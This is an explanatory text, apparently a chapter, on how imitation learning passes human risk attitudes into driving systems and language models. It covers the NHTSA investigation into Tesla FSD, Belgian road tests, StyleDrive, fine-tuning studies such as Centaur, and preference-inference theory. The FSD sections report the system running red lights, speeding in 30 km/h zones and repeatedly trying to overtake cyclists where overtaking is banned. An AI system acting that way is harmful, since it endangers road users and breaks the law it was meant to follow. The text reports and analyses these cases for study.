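Choosing better drivers helps only if a few people make most of the full stops and those people are chosen. Choosing by five-star ratings may miss them, because passengers might find a gentle roll through a stop sign more comfortable than a complete stop.

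Nothing in the recordings marks the rare full stops as the correct ones, so the rule has to come from outside the data. Once engineers have decided that the car must stop, they can still use the recordings, for instance by giving the full stops extra weight. If each one counts $w$ times, their share of the training data at stop signs becomes

$$\frac{0.005\,w}{0.005\,w+0.995}$$

If only one in 200 recorded stops is a full stop, each full stop has to be counted 199 times to make up half of the data, and 19,701 times to make up 99 per cent. With such large weights, the car's behaviour at every stop sign would depend on a few unusual recordings. If most of the drivers in those recordings stopped because someone was crossing, the policy could learn to stop for pedestrians and keep rolling when the road is empty. Engineers could avoid this by recording new demonstrations from drivers told to stop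 every time, or by penalising the policy in simulation when it fails to stop.

### The US investigation into traffic violations

On 7 October 2025 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation, PE25012, into traffic violations by cars using FSD. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) lists about 2.88 million cars with the system and 58 reports, which include 14 crashes and 23 injuries but no deaths.

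Most of the reports concern cars that ran red lights at junctions or moved into oncoming lanes, for example during a turn or by crossing a double yellow line. Six of the red-light cases ended in a crash with other vehicles, and four of those crashes caused injuries. In a smaller group of reports, cars allegedly went straight from turn-only lanes or turned from lanes meant for going straight. By December, NHTSA had 62 complaints, 14 reports filed under a federal crash-reporting order and 4 media reports, according to its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025).

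NHTSA does not attribute any of this to imitation, and much of it doesn't resemble a common human habit. Few people wait at a red light and then drive into the junction while it is still red, but at least some of the cars appear to have done so. Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since taken action. That suggests a problem with how the system handled that junction, more than a general tendency to run red lights.

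Under the December letter, Tesla has to describe, for every crash, how the system classified the traffic signals, signs and lane markings, whether it was right, and what it planned to do next. This information could help settle the matter. A copied habit would be a plausible cause if a car correctly identified a red light and planned to drive through it, but if it classified the light as green, the fault would lie in its perception.

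PE25012 is a preliminary evaluation, which TribLive describes as the first step before NHTSA could seek a recall. Tesla's answers were due on 19 January 2026. Electrek (2026) reports that a second extension, in February, moved the deadline for crash data to 9 March, and NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) then gave Tesla until 17 April to provide the last details of individual crashes. The investigation appears to still be open. A separate NHTSA investigation has advanced further, to an engineering analysis, but it concerns hazards the system may miss in poor visibility, according to CBT News' *NHTSA escalates Tesla FSD investigation after additional crashes*.

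### Speeding in Belgium

Speeding is more likely to be a copied habit, because so many people do it. In June 2026 Belgium became the fifth European country to approve FSD, according to Belga News Agency's *Belgium approves Tesla self-driving technology for public roads* (2026). Sinkewicz (2026) reports in *Tesla Full Self-Driving repeatedly exceeded speed limits* that in September a Belgian road-safety group published a test of the system around Brussels.

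The group Johanna.be found that FSD averaged 44 km/h in 55 per cent of the 30 km/h zones it tested. But *Study Finds that FSD Drives like a Homicidal Maniac Around Cyclists* (Landymore, 2026) also reports that the system displayed the wrong speed limit in 90 per cent of the zones. It could drive through a zone at 50 km/h moments after correctly identifying a 30 km/h sign.

The car sped in 55 per cent of zones, and the display showed the right limit in only 10 per cent. Even if the car sped in every zone where the display was right, the display was wrong in more than four-fifths of the zones where the car sped. If the system was using the displayed limit, most of the speeding could have come from following the wrong limit.

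The wrong limit doesn't fully account for the car's speed, though. In at least 35 per cent of zones, the display was wrong but the car wasn't counted as speeding, perhaps because traffic or a narrow street slowed it down. Imitation may also have contributed to the speeding, since a network trained on video could learn to drive at the speed people usually choose on similar-looking streets. To separate these explanations, testers would need the car's speeds in the zones where the display was right, and the speeds of human drivers on the same streets.

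Johanna.be also tested the system on six cycle streets, where bicycles have priority and cars may not overtake them. The system did not indicate the 30 km/h limit correctly on any of them. It repeatedly tried to overtake cyclists, and the supervising driver had to stop it several times. Elsewhere it drove fairly courteously and often gave way to cyclists without being forced to.

Overtaking a cyclist is legal on most roads. If few of the training clips came from cycle streets, the system could have learned a lawful habit from its demonstrators and applied it where the law is different. This would be a failure of imitation, but not a case of copying anyone's appetite for risk. According to EVWire, Belgian officials had designed a 5,000-kilometre official test to cover features of Belgian roads that differ from the Dutch network, including cycle streets, additional signs and the detection of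 built-up areas.

Speed limits that apply only at certain hours raise a similar problem. The University of Queensland (2026) described a 100-day road test in which FSD struggled with school zones. FSD also weaved from side to side almost every time it approached one small bridge, which it probably did not learn from experienced drivers. In October 2026 NHTSA began reviewing a petition about Tesla's robotaxis, which allegedly exceed the limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) lists four incidents and no crashes.

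A network could speed in school zones even if every demonstrator obeyed the law. As a made-up example, suppose drivers pass a school at 30 km/h when the school-zone limit is active and 50 km/h otherwise, and a fifth of the clips come from active hours. A policy trained with squared error that can't tell the two cases apart would drive at 46 km/h all day. The chess network that had no clock did the same kind of averaging.

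### How StyleDrive labels driving style

Regulators mostly see violations, but researchers can also compare drivers who stay within the law. *StyleDrive* (Hao, Jing and colleagues, 2025) labels nearly 30,000 clips of real driving as aggressive, normal or conservative. More than 16 drivers recorded the clips in the United States and Singapore.

Every clip was assessed in two ways. The first used fixed rules about speed, acceleration and distance to other vehicles, with different thresholds for each road situation. At a crosswalk, for example, a driver counted as conservative if their average speed was well below normal, such as under 2 metres per second. High speed, hard acceleration or a general trend of speeding up counted as aggressive. In the second, a model that interprets video answered questions such as whether the driver seemed cautious around pedestrians.

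Hao and colleagues labelled a clip aggressive if either assessment did, but conservative only if both agreed. Everything else became normal, and people reviewed the borderline cases. The shares varied widely between situations:

| Situation | Aggressive | Normal | Conservative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal roads, e.g. at hotels and airports | 37.3% | 58.8% | 3.9% |
| Changing lanes | 32.4% | 54.9% | 12.7% |
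| Crosswalks | 14.7% | 80.3% | 5.0% |
| Following a lane | 10.8% | 85.1% | 4.1% |
| Country roads | 6.2% | 90.9% | 2.9% |
| Car parks | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Aggressive clips outnumber conservative ones everywhere except in car parks, but the labelling rule alone could produce such a difference. If each assessment independently marked 10 per cent of clips as aggressive and 10 per cent as conservative, the combined labels would be 19 per cent aggressive and 1 per cent conservative. The real assessments probably agreed more often than independent ones would, so the distortion would be smaller.

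Hao and colleagues use clips that start from similar positions to illustrate how drivers differ. At one junction, where another vehicle was merging from a side road, an aggressive driver kept driving fast past the merge point. A normal driver slowed down moderately but still went first, and a conservative driver braked to let the other vehicle in. These are selected examples, so they show that large differences occur but not how common they are.

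The labels also apply to individual clips, so we can't tell from them whether anyone drives aggressively most of the time. A driver who hurries through one junction may creep through the next. To show a lasting attitude to risk, researchers would have to find that the same drivers were bolder than others across many comparable situations.

### Do trained models reproduce the labelled style?

Hao and colleagues added the label as an input to DiffusionDrive, a network that plans a car's path from camera and laser data. They trained it on clips of all three styles, then tested it with each clip's own label and with one label fixed for every clip. The fixed labels work as a simple style control. In the tests, a simulator replayed recorded traffic that did not react to the car. Higher scores are better:

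| Label given to the network | Avoiding collisions | Time to collision | Progress | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No label (original network) | 96.66 | 90.63 | 80.39 | 79.33 |
| Always aggressive | 97.38 | 92.01 | 84.01 | 83.04 |
| Always normal | 97.66 | 92.16 | 84.21 | 83.52 |
| Always conservative | 98.23 | 94.98 | 81.36 | 83.90 |
| Each clip's own label | 97.81 | 92.81 | 84.84 | 84.10 |

The network responded to the label in the expected direction. Changing the label from aggressive to conservative cut the points lost for collisions by about a third, from 2.62 to 1.77. The test also scored time to collision, which is how long the car has before it would hit something on its planned path. To pass, a plan needed at least 0.8 seconds for aggressive driving, 1.0 for normal and 1.2 for conservative. The conservative setting scored highest even though its threshold was the strictest.

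The progress score is harder to interpret, because it compares the distance the network plans to cover in four seconds, $d$, with the distance the human driver covered, $d_h$:

$$\max\left(1-1.2\left(\frac{d-d_h}{R}\right)^2,\;0\right)$$

The tolerance $R$ is between 3 and 7 metres and grows with the distance the human covered. If the human covered 30 metres, $R$ is 6, and a plan of 27 metres scores 0.7, the same as a plan of 33. The conservative setting's lower score therefore means that its plans matched the human drivers' distances less closely, but it doesn't show whether the car was slower.

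With each clip's own label, the network also planned paths closer to the human ones, and the average error fell by 14 per cent, from 1.167 to 1.001 metres. Hao and colleagues derived the labels from how the car moved during the clip. If that includes the seconds the network has to predict, part of the improvement may come from the label itself, because "aggressive" would already indicate that the car is about to go fast.

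The fixed labels are the same for every clip, so they give no such hint. Even so, the network kept between 78 and 96 per cent of the gain in the overall score when using them. All three fixed settings, including the aggressive one, also avoided collisions better than the original network. The original network may have done worse because it had to average over styles that don't mix well, like the routes on either side of the pillar in the workshop. But the version with labels also has extra layers, which might have improved its driving anyway. Training the same enlarged network with randomly assigned labels would show how much of the gain comes from separating the styles.

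## Risk preferences in language models trained on examples of choices

A driver's speed through a junction depends on their attitude to risk, but also on their skill and on dangers that the recording may not show. A written gamble avoids most of this problem because the question states every payoff and its odds. For example, a questionnaire used in financial planning offers a choice between 1,000 dollars in cash, a 50 per cent chance of 5,000 dollars, a 25 per cent chance of 10,000 dollars and a 5 per cent chance of 100,000 dollars. The three gambles pay 2,500, 2,500 and 5,000 dollars on average, so anyone who takes the cash gives up an average of at least 1,500 dollars for certainty. Researchers can put the same questions to a language model before and after training and measure the change in its answers.

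A language model is first pretrained to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, and can then be fine-tuned, or trained further, on a smaller set of examples. When those examples are questions with recorded answers, fine-tuning is behaviour cloning, with the question as the situation and the answer as the action. It uses the same cross-entropy penalty as the pooled policy in the workshop, so the model also learns a weighted average of different people's answers.

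When a model is trained on the pooled choices of people with different risk preferences, its answers can suggest a preference that none of them has. Suppose people choose between a certain sum and a coin flip that pays 100 dollars or nothing. Half of them take any certain sum above 30 dollars, and the other half take only sums above 50. Offered a certain 40 dollars, the model accepts half the time. A researcher who fitted a single utility function to the model's answers would find an erratic, mildly risk-averse chooser who values the coin flip at about 40 dollars, even though every person in the dataset chose consistently and none valued it at 40.

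### Training on choices generated by a formula

The cleanest experiments use artificial choosers whose attitude to risk is known exactly. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, gave each chooser a utility function and had it pick between a riskier lottery $R$ and a safer one $S$. The probability of picking the riskier one was

$$P(R)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\,(U(R)-U(S))}}$$

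where $U$ is a lottery's average utility and $\beta$ sets how reliably the chooser takes the better option. They fine-tuned six open models on these choices and then tested them on new lotteries.

The table compares ordinary fine-tuning with direct preference optimisation (DPO) for one of the models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. DPO trains the model to favour the chosen option over the rejected one more strongly than it did originally. The last column shows the accuracy of the formula that generated the choices, which is below 100 per cent because the choices are partly random.

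| Artificial chooser | Fine-tuning | DPO | Formula itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately risk-averse (logarithmic utility) | 83.4% | 92.2% | 94.3% |
| Strongly risk-averse (exponential utility) | 68.0% | 90.9% | 98.6% |
| Risk-seeking | 92.3% | 98.3% | 99.9% |
| Weighs losses more than gains (prospect theory) | 85.2% | 92.6% | 94.7% |

The risk-seeking chooser was probably the easiest to copy. Its utility grows as the sixth power of the payoff, so a model could do well by picking the lottery with the larger top prize. Showing a model up to 40 of the choices in its prompt, without training, did not improve its accuracy.

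The learned preference carried over only partly to other kinds of risk. Wang and colleagues gave the DPO-trained models a questionnaire about financial, ethical, health, recreational and social risks. The model trained on the most risk-seeking choices scored highest for financial risk-taking, but the differences between models were much smaller in the other four areas. Training on lotteries for money may therefore change how a model treats financial risk more than how it treats other risks.

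Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, first measured the attitudes that twelve models already had. Each model chose between investments described by their average return $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, both in per cent. They summarised its choices with the utility

$$V=\mu-\beta\,(\sigma^2+\mu^2)$$

in which a larger $\beta$ means more risk aversion (this $\beta$ is unrelated to the one in the previous formula). All twelve models were risk-averse, but $\beta$ ranged from 0.0031 for Qwen3-8B to 0.0114 for Ministral-3-8B. To see what that means, compare an investment returning 10 per cent with a standard deviation of 30 and one returning 6 per cent with a standard deviation of 15. The two are equally good at a $\beta$ of about 0.0054, so Qwen would tend to choose the first and Ministral the second.

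They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, which started at 0.009, towards two target values. Training adjusted the model's odds of choosing each investment in a pair to match the odds the formula implied. On new pairs, the model with a target of 0.0001 measured 0.000087, and the one with a target of 0.0045 measured 0.00456. Buchanan and Foster report that both targets lie within the 95 per cent confidence intervals, but both fall just outside the intervals calculated from their standard errors. The differences from the targets are too small to matter for most choices.

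These measurements cover answers that a model gives in a single word or letter, without reasoning first. They also depend on how the question is laid out. Most of the twelve models strongly favoured one position when the two investments were identical, and adding a third, clearly worse investment changed the odds of choosing one of the original two over the other. Buchanan and Foster corrected for position by asking every question in both orders.

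Examples that involve no gambles can still change a model's attitude to risk. *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong* reports that fine-tuning on positive rather than negative text changed how much risk models took, even when the text had nothing to do with finance. It also reports that showing models a cheerful but irrelevant image raised their share of risky choices by 16.8 percentage points, while their stated estimates of the odds hardly changed. A writer's tone could therefore influence a model's risk-taking even if the writer never made a risky choice.

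A model may also be able to describe a preference it has learned. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) fine-tuned models on the preferences of 100 agents choosing between two options, asked the models to report those preferences, and concluded that they could. Such reports could help when nobody has measured the demonstrators' attitudes, but researchers would still have to check the reports against the model's choices.

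### Training on people's choices

Formulas are more consistent than people, so human data is a harder test. Iwamoto, Ishihara and Ida (2025), in *Comparing Risk Preferences and Loss Aversion in Humans and AI*, surveyed 4,838 people about risky choices and gave the same questions to a language model, which answered as personas built from demographic details. Both the people and the model chose cautiously when the questions involved gains, but the model took more risks than the people did when they involved losses. Fine-tuning the model on the human choices brought its distribution of preferences closer to the people's, as measured by Wasserstein distance, with the greatest improvement for losses.

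In the largest experiment of this kind, *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) collected 10.7 million choices by 60,092 participants in 160 psychology experiments, including gambles, memory tests and learning tasks. They wrote out each experiment as text and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on it, computing the training loss only on the text that recorded participants' responses.

The researchers tested Centaur on a tenth of the participants, whom they had kept out of the training data. Its average penalty on their responses was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama before fine-tuning and 0.56 for psychologists' specialised models. This means Centaur typically assigned a probability of about 64 per cent to the response a person actually made, compared with 56 per cent for Llama and 57 per cent for the specialised models. Centaur predicted responses better than the specialised models in all but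 one of the experiments compared.

Centaur predicts each response from the participant's earlier responses in the same experiment, so it is a history-dependent policy and can adapt to the person. Binz and colleagues also ran it without a participant, feeding its own responses back in. On one learning task, it planned ahead in some runs, simply repeated choices that had been rewarded in others, and mixed the two in the rest, much as different people do. This resembles the workshop's fleet of robots, in which each robot settled into one operator's style.

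### What the critics tested

Predicting someone's next choice is easier than behaving like them. If a person chooses one of two options 50 times and then switches to the other for good, the rule "same as last time" predicts every choice after the first except the switch. But if the rule is used to generate a whole sequence of choices, it never switches.

*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) found a similar problem in Centaur. The test had one option that gave a reward 80 per cent of the time and another that did so 20 per cent of the time, and the odds swapped after 50 trials. Centaur predicted a simulated learner's choices better than the original Llama did. But when it made its own choices, it adapted less to the swap than Llama, and in some runs it kept choosing the option that was now less likely to give a reward.

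Namazova and colleagues also disagree with Binz and colleagues about a task in which people explore more when they have six choices left than when they have one. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur explored about as much as people did. Namazova and colleagues found that the number of remaining choices didn't affect Centaur the way it affects people. The two teams compared different statistics, which may explain part of the disagreement.

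Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested Centaur on the four tasks where it had done best, but removed information it should have needed. When they deleted the instructions, or replaced them with an order to always answer "J", Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models on all four tasks. When they deleted everything except the sequence of keys participants had pressed, it still did better than those models on two. Centaur predicted best with the full text, so it was using some of the removed information.

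A model given only key presses has no information about which options were risky, but it can still predict well if people tend to repeat or alternate their answers. A good overall score is therefore weak evidence that Centaur learned how people weigh odds against payoffs. The evidence would be stronger if changing the odds in a gamble changed Centaur's choices the way it changes people's.

Other objections concern whether Centaur works like a human mind. According to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*, Bowers and colleagues found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's. That counts against Centaur as a theory of the mind, but a model could reproduce a person's attitude to risk without having a human memory.

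### Following the same person from task to task

Centaur's training data doesn't link one person's choices across experiments, so the model can't learn from it whether someone who gambles boldly is also bold in other tasks. For *Cross-Centaur*, Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026) collected linked data from 601 people. Each person did tasks from two of four groups: learning from rewards, trade-offs, recognising patterns and dealing with other people. The trade-off tasks were one-off gambles, a card task and choices between sooner and later rewards. Asano and colleagues first trained a smaller version of Centaur, then trained it further to predict a person's choices in one task from their choices in another.

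To check that the model used information about the individual, the researchers varied its input. On trade-off tasks, the model typically gave a probability of about 41 per cent to a person's actual choice when it had only a description of the task, 42 per cent when it also had a different person's record, and 45 per cent when it had the person's own record instead. Most of this small gain therefore came from information about that person.

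The results for the individual tasks are less encouraging. For new participants, the average penalty on one-off gambles was 0.411 with or without the extra training. When Asano and colleagues left the gamble task out of the extra training, the penalty was slightly higher with that training (0.520) than without it (0.505). Results on the card task, which also measures willingness to take risks, hardly changed either.

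They then tested whether a small network could predict a person's tendencies, such as risk preference, from the model's internal states. When the model had been given the person's choices in another trade-off task, the small network was right 75 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent before the extra training. When the choices came from a different group of tasks, accuracy was only 48 per cent, up from 44. The model had learned something about individuals that carried over between similar tasks, though this doesn't show that it used the information to predict their gambles.

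The model also understated differences between people on one of the reward-learning tasks, where its predictions of how well they would do varied less than their actual results. A model can therefore rank individuals in roughly the right order and still make the boldest and the most cautious look too similar.

### Whether biases come from pretraining or fine-tuning

A fine-tuned model's caution may come from the people who wrote its examples or from its pretraining text. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tried to separate the two sources by swapping fine-tuning datasets between two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. They fine-tuned each model on the instructions and answers that developers had used for it and, separately, on those used for the other model. They ran each combination three times with different random seeds.

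They scored every resulting model on 32 cognitive biases, including the certainty effect, people's tendency to give extra weight to an outcome that is certain. Scores run from −1 to 1, and a positive score means the model shows the human bias. In the developers' own versions, fine-tuning had raised T5's certainty effect from 0.09 to 0.17 and lowered OLMo's from zero to −0.13. After the swap, most models kept the direction of their pretrained model, whichever dataset they had learned from.

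The full set of biases showed the same pattern. Itzhak and colleagues grouped the models in two ways and measured how compact and separate the groups were, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Grouping by pretrained model scored 0.104, grouping by fine-tuning data scored 0.028, and random groups scored 0.014. Pretraining mattered more, but 0.104 is low, and models with the same pretraining differed a good deal. Changing only the random seed noticeably altered some biases.

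OLMo and T5 also differ in size and design, so the effect may not come only from their training text. Itzhak and colleagues found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned. Those two models are about the same size, which makes size a less likely explanation.

These results are compatible with the experiments on lotteries. Itzhak and colleagues used general instructions and answers, which contain few direct lessons about risk, whereas Wang and colleagues and Buchanan and Foster trained models on thousands of risky choices or on the exact odds for them. Fine-tuning can evidently replace a model's attitude to risk when the examples are about risk, but much of the original attitude probably remains when the examples are general. If a company fine-tunes a model on its advisers' letters and the model then gives cautious advice, the caution may have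 come from the original model rather than the advisers.

### Raters and identified experts

Developers also train language models on people's judgements of answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare or score a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and developers then train the first model to give answers with high predicted ratings. If raters favour cautious advice, RLHF can pass their caution on to the model even though they wrote none of the answers.

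The choice of raters can make a large difference. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the least consistent raters from two datasets of ratings. This reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 per cent of prompts. The inconsistent raters' errors were therefore not just noise, but leaned in particular directions.

A bias that all the raters share is harder to detect. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers how sustained strain might change the kind of answer raters prefer. Developers usually test the second model on ratings they held back from training. If those ratings come from the same strained raters, the model can pass the test because it has learned the effects of the strain. The size of any such effect is unknown.

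Both papers concern ratings in general, and neither measures how raters' own attitudes to risk affect a model. Few studies train separate models on different identified people and compare the results. A direct test could start with two financial advisers, one bold and one cautious, who answer the same clients' questions. Researchers would fine-tune copies of one pretrained model on each adviser's answers, using several random seeds, and give every copy the same gambles before and after training. If the copies trained on the bold adviser's answers then chose riskier gambles than the others, by more than the variation between seeds could explain, the difference would have come from the advisers' answers.

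## Telling a risk attitude apart from a goal or a mistake

Suppose a robot has learned from operator C to take the detour. Whether an engineer should correct it depends on why C takes the detour. C may know the odds and be risk-averse. C may care only about average time but believe that 20 per cent of trips through the gap end in a collision, when the true figure is 5 per cent. Or C may dislike driving through the gap as much as a 15-second delay.

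With these made-up figures, all three versions of C rate the gap at 30 seconds. If C judges a route by the worst 25 per cent of its outcomes, the gap's CVaR is $10+5/0.25=30$ seconds. If C has the false belief, the expected time is $10+0.2\times100=30$ seconds. If C dislikes the gap, C adds a 15-second penalty to the true average of 15 seconds. The detour takes 20 seconds, so all three versions choose it and their recordings are identical.

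A robot working for C should take the detour if C is cautious or dislikes the gap, but a mistaken C would be better off if the robot used the gap.

Some robot-safety methods rely on this kind of inference. *Semantic-Metric Bayesian Risk Fields* (2025) combines prior assumptions about danger with the areas people avoid and the detours they take to estimate how dangerous each place is. Such a method could not tell a dangerous gap from an unpleasant one using C's recordings alone.

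### Why behaviour alone cannot settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a pair. One part is a reward function $R$, which represents what the person wants. The other is a planner $p$, which turns a reward function into behaviour and contains all of the person's skill, false beliefs and biases. The pair explains the person's policy $\pi$ if

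$$p(R)=\pi$$

An observer sees only the policy $\pi$. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that every reward function can explain every policy, given a suitable planner. They do this simply by choosing a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces $\pi$. For example, C might want to crash as often as possible but be very bad at it.

More recordings do not help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. A robot cannot find a safe compromise either, because whatever it does, there is some reward function under which it falls short of the best policy by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

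This ambiguity is worse than the usual one in inverse reinforcement learning, where researchers assume they know how the person plans. Even under that assumption, according to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), behaviour in one environment fixes the reward only up to a term that depends on the situation. Observing optimal behaviour in enough different environments can remove most of this ambiguity. But if researchers don't know how the person plans, no number of environments is guaranteed to be enough.

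### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation, and find that very short programs can describe absurd explanations. Applied to C, three of these are:

- C wants nothing, and takes the detour regardless.
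- C wants only to take the detour, and does so.
- C wants to avoid the detour, and always does the opposite of what C wants.

Each of these explanations adds very little to a bare description of C's behaviour. Any explanation has to reproduce that behaviour, so none can be much shorter than the description. A realistic explanation needs more detail, such as how far C overestimates the danger and in which situations. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, in which an irrelevant number affects how much people will pay for something. The effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a full account of a person's biases would have to include details like this.

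Reversing both the reward function and the planner leaves behaviour unchanged and barely lengthens the program that describes them. Choosing the simplest explanation therefore can't separate an operator who wants to save time from one who wants to waste it but chooses the actions that least serve that goal.

These results depend on a programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that realistic explanations are longer, and support this with informal arguments, such as the disagreement between cultures about what counts as rational. But the reversal argument does not depend on that conjecture, and is enough to show that simplicity alone can't determine which explanation is right.

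They conclude that observers need "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or what counts as reasonable planning. People routinely judge one another's motives and often agree, so they presumably share such assumptions already. In the workshop, the engineer can reasonably assume that operators are trying to deliver parts. This rules out the possibility that C wants to crash, but C could still be cautious, be mistaken or hate gaps.

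### Learning how a person plans

According to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), researchers can make an assumed model of a person more realistic by adding known biases by hand or by trying to learn the model from data. Shah and colleagues tried to learn the model, using simulated demonstrators in grid mazes with seven rewarding or harmful squares. Moves sometimes slipped sideways, so walking beside a harmful square was risky.

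The planner was a neural network that took a maze and a reward function and produced a policy. Training could adjust the planner to fit known rewards, adjust the rewards to fit a known planner, or adjust both together.

Both versions of the method assumed that a demonstrator plans the same way in every maze. In one version, the researchers supplied the true rewards for 7,000 of the 8,000 mazes. The network learned the planner from those and then inferred the rewards in the remaining 1,000. In the other, they supplied no rewards. They first trained the planner on optimal behaviour and then adjusted the planner and rewards together, which assumes that the demonstrator is close to optimal.

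There were twelve simulated demonstrators. The underconfident ones expected more slips than actually happened and took long routes around harmful squares, like the C who overestimates the collision rate. The overconfident ones expected too few slips. Shah and colleagues scored each method by having a robot plan perfectly for the inferred rewards and measuring how much of the maximum true reward it earned:

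| Demonstrator | Assume optimal | Assume optimal with noise | Learn planner, some rewards known | Learn planner, near-optimal start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underconfident | 88.0% | 74.7% | 86.7% | 88.5% |
| Overconfident | 87.5% | 70.7% | 82.1% | 86.7% |
| Underconfident, noisy | 86.7% | 91.3% | 91.2% | 92.4% |
| Overconfident, noisy | 7.0% | 84.1% | 79.2% | 86.3% |
| Average of all twelve | 67.0% | 79.7% | 89.5% | 86.4% |

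On average, learning the planner worked better than either fixed assumption, though assuming optimal behaviour did about as well for the underconfident demonstrator without noise. The network was an imperfect planner. When Shah and colleagues replaced it with an exact calculation that assumed an optimal demonstrator, the score for the underconfident demonstrator without noise rose to 98.9 per cent. The same calculation scored only 8.7 per cent for the noisy overconfident demonstrator, so exact planning did not make up for a badly wrong assumption.

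Without the initial training on optimal behaviour, joint learning earned only 2.6 per cent of the maximum reward. Yet this version correctly predicted 72.0 per cent of the underconfident demonstrator's moves in new mazes, compared with 62.9 per cent for the version with the initial training. A planner and a reward function can thus predict behaviour well together even when the reward function is useless as a goal, as one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument.

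An engineer could use the version with known rewards by paying C only for speed on some jobs, learning from those jobs how C plans, and then inferring C's goals on other jobs. This would work only if C plans the same way on both kinds of job. Shah and colleagues call that a strong assumption, since people probably have different biases in different tasks. Their scores also measure only whether a robot ends up earning the right rewards. A robot can often do that by finding the best square, without knowing why the demonstrator took a long route to it.

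### How much harm a slightly wrong model does

Any model of a person will be wrong to some extent. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) shows that, in the worst case, a tiny error in the model can cause a very large error in the inferred reward. However, the proof uses an artificial demonstrator whose bias affects exactly the actions that happen to be in the recordings.

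Under a further condition, they prove that the error stays in proportion:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2\big]\;\le\;\frac{2}{c}\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^*\,\|\,\tilde\pi)\big]$$

Here $\theta^*$ is the set of numbers that defines the true reward, and $\tilde\theta$ is the inferred set. The term on the right measures how far the person's actual behaviour $\pi^*$ is from the assumed model $\tilde\pi$, averaged over the situations the person meets.

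The condition is that the logarithm of each action's probability, plotted against the reward's parameters, has a single peak and a curvature of at least $c$. Roughly, an action that becomes less attractive as the reward changes in one direction can't become more attractive again if the reward keeps changing that way. If someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, for example, making chocolate more rewarding should never make them switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues also give a simple navigation problem in which this seemingly natural condition fails.

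In the workshop, suppose C's choices vary enough to show how strongly C prefers the detour. The engineer assumes that C knows the true collision rate of 5 per cent, but C believes it is 6. The extra percentage point adds 1 second to the time C expects the gap to take, so the engineer wrongly infers that C has a dislike of the gap itself worth 1 second. If C believes the rate is 20 per cent, the false dislike grows to 15 seconds. A robot that acted on this dislike would keep taking the detour even after someone made the gap perfectly safe.

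*Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes, makes the general point that when the model leaves out something relevant, the learned reward may include the effects of a person's beliefs or constraints. A supervisor's order to stay out of the gap would also look like a dislike of it.

Hong and colleagues tested their result in grid mazes where 30 per cent of moves went in an unintended direction. Some simulated demonstrators underestimated how often this happened, and others were short-sighted. In a lunar-landing game, they simulated players who misjudged the engines' power or had not finished learning. In each case, small differences between the assumed and actual behaviour led to small errors in the inferred reward.

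Hong and colleagues then recorded ten people playing the landing game. The players often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways to reach the landing pad. The researchers trained one policy on all ten people's recordings and treated it as the true human policy. They then mixed it with a near-optimal policy in different proportions to produce models of varying accuracy. The more accurate the model, the closer the inferred location of the landing pad was to the real one.

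This is encouraging for engineers who can improve their models gradually. But the unknown reward in the test was a single number. The "human" was a pooled policy, so the test doesn't show how well the method would work for any one player. The theorem also assumes that a perfect model of the person would give a unique answer, which leaves Armstrong and Mindermann's problem unsolved.

A bias can even help an observer infer what a person wants, if the observer knows about the bias. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person moves away from a hole whatever the two nearby rewards are worth, so the move reveals nothing about the rewards. An optimist takes the chance and heads for the larger reward, so the observer can tell which one is larger.

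### Inferring a range of odds from driving

Other researchers build risk into the model of the person from the start. Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, infer both a person's goal and their attitude to risk. They use the family of coherent risk measures, which includes the average, CVaR and the worst case. A theorem from finance shows that every measure in this family has the form

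$$\rho(Z)=\max_{q\in\mathcal{Q}}\;\mathbb{E}_q[Z]$$

where $Z$ is the cost and $\mathcal{Q}$ is a set of possible odds. The person acts as though the worst odds in the set were true. Singh and colleagues infer the set, which they call the risk envelope, from the person's choices.

For a C who judges by the worst 25 per cent of outcomes, the set contains every collision rate from zero to 20 per cent. The worst of these for a trip through the gap is 20 per cent, so this C behaves exactly like a risk-neutral C who believes the rate is 20 per cent. The two would differ if C benefited from a collision, because the cautious C would then act on the lowest rate in the set, zero, while the mistaken C would still expect 20 per cent.

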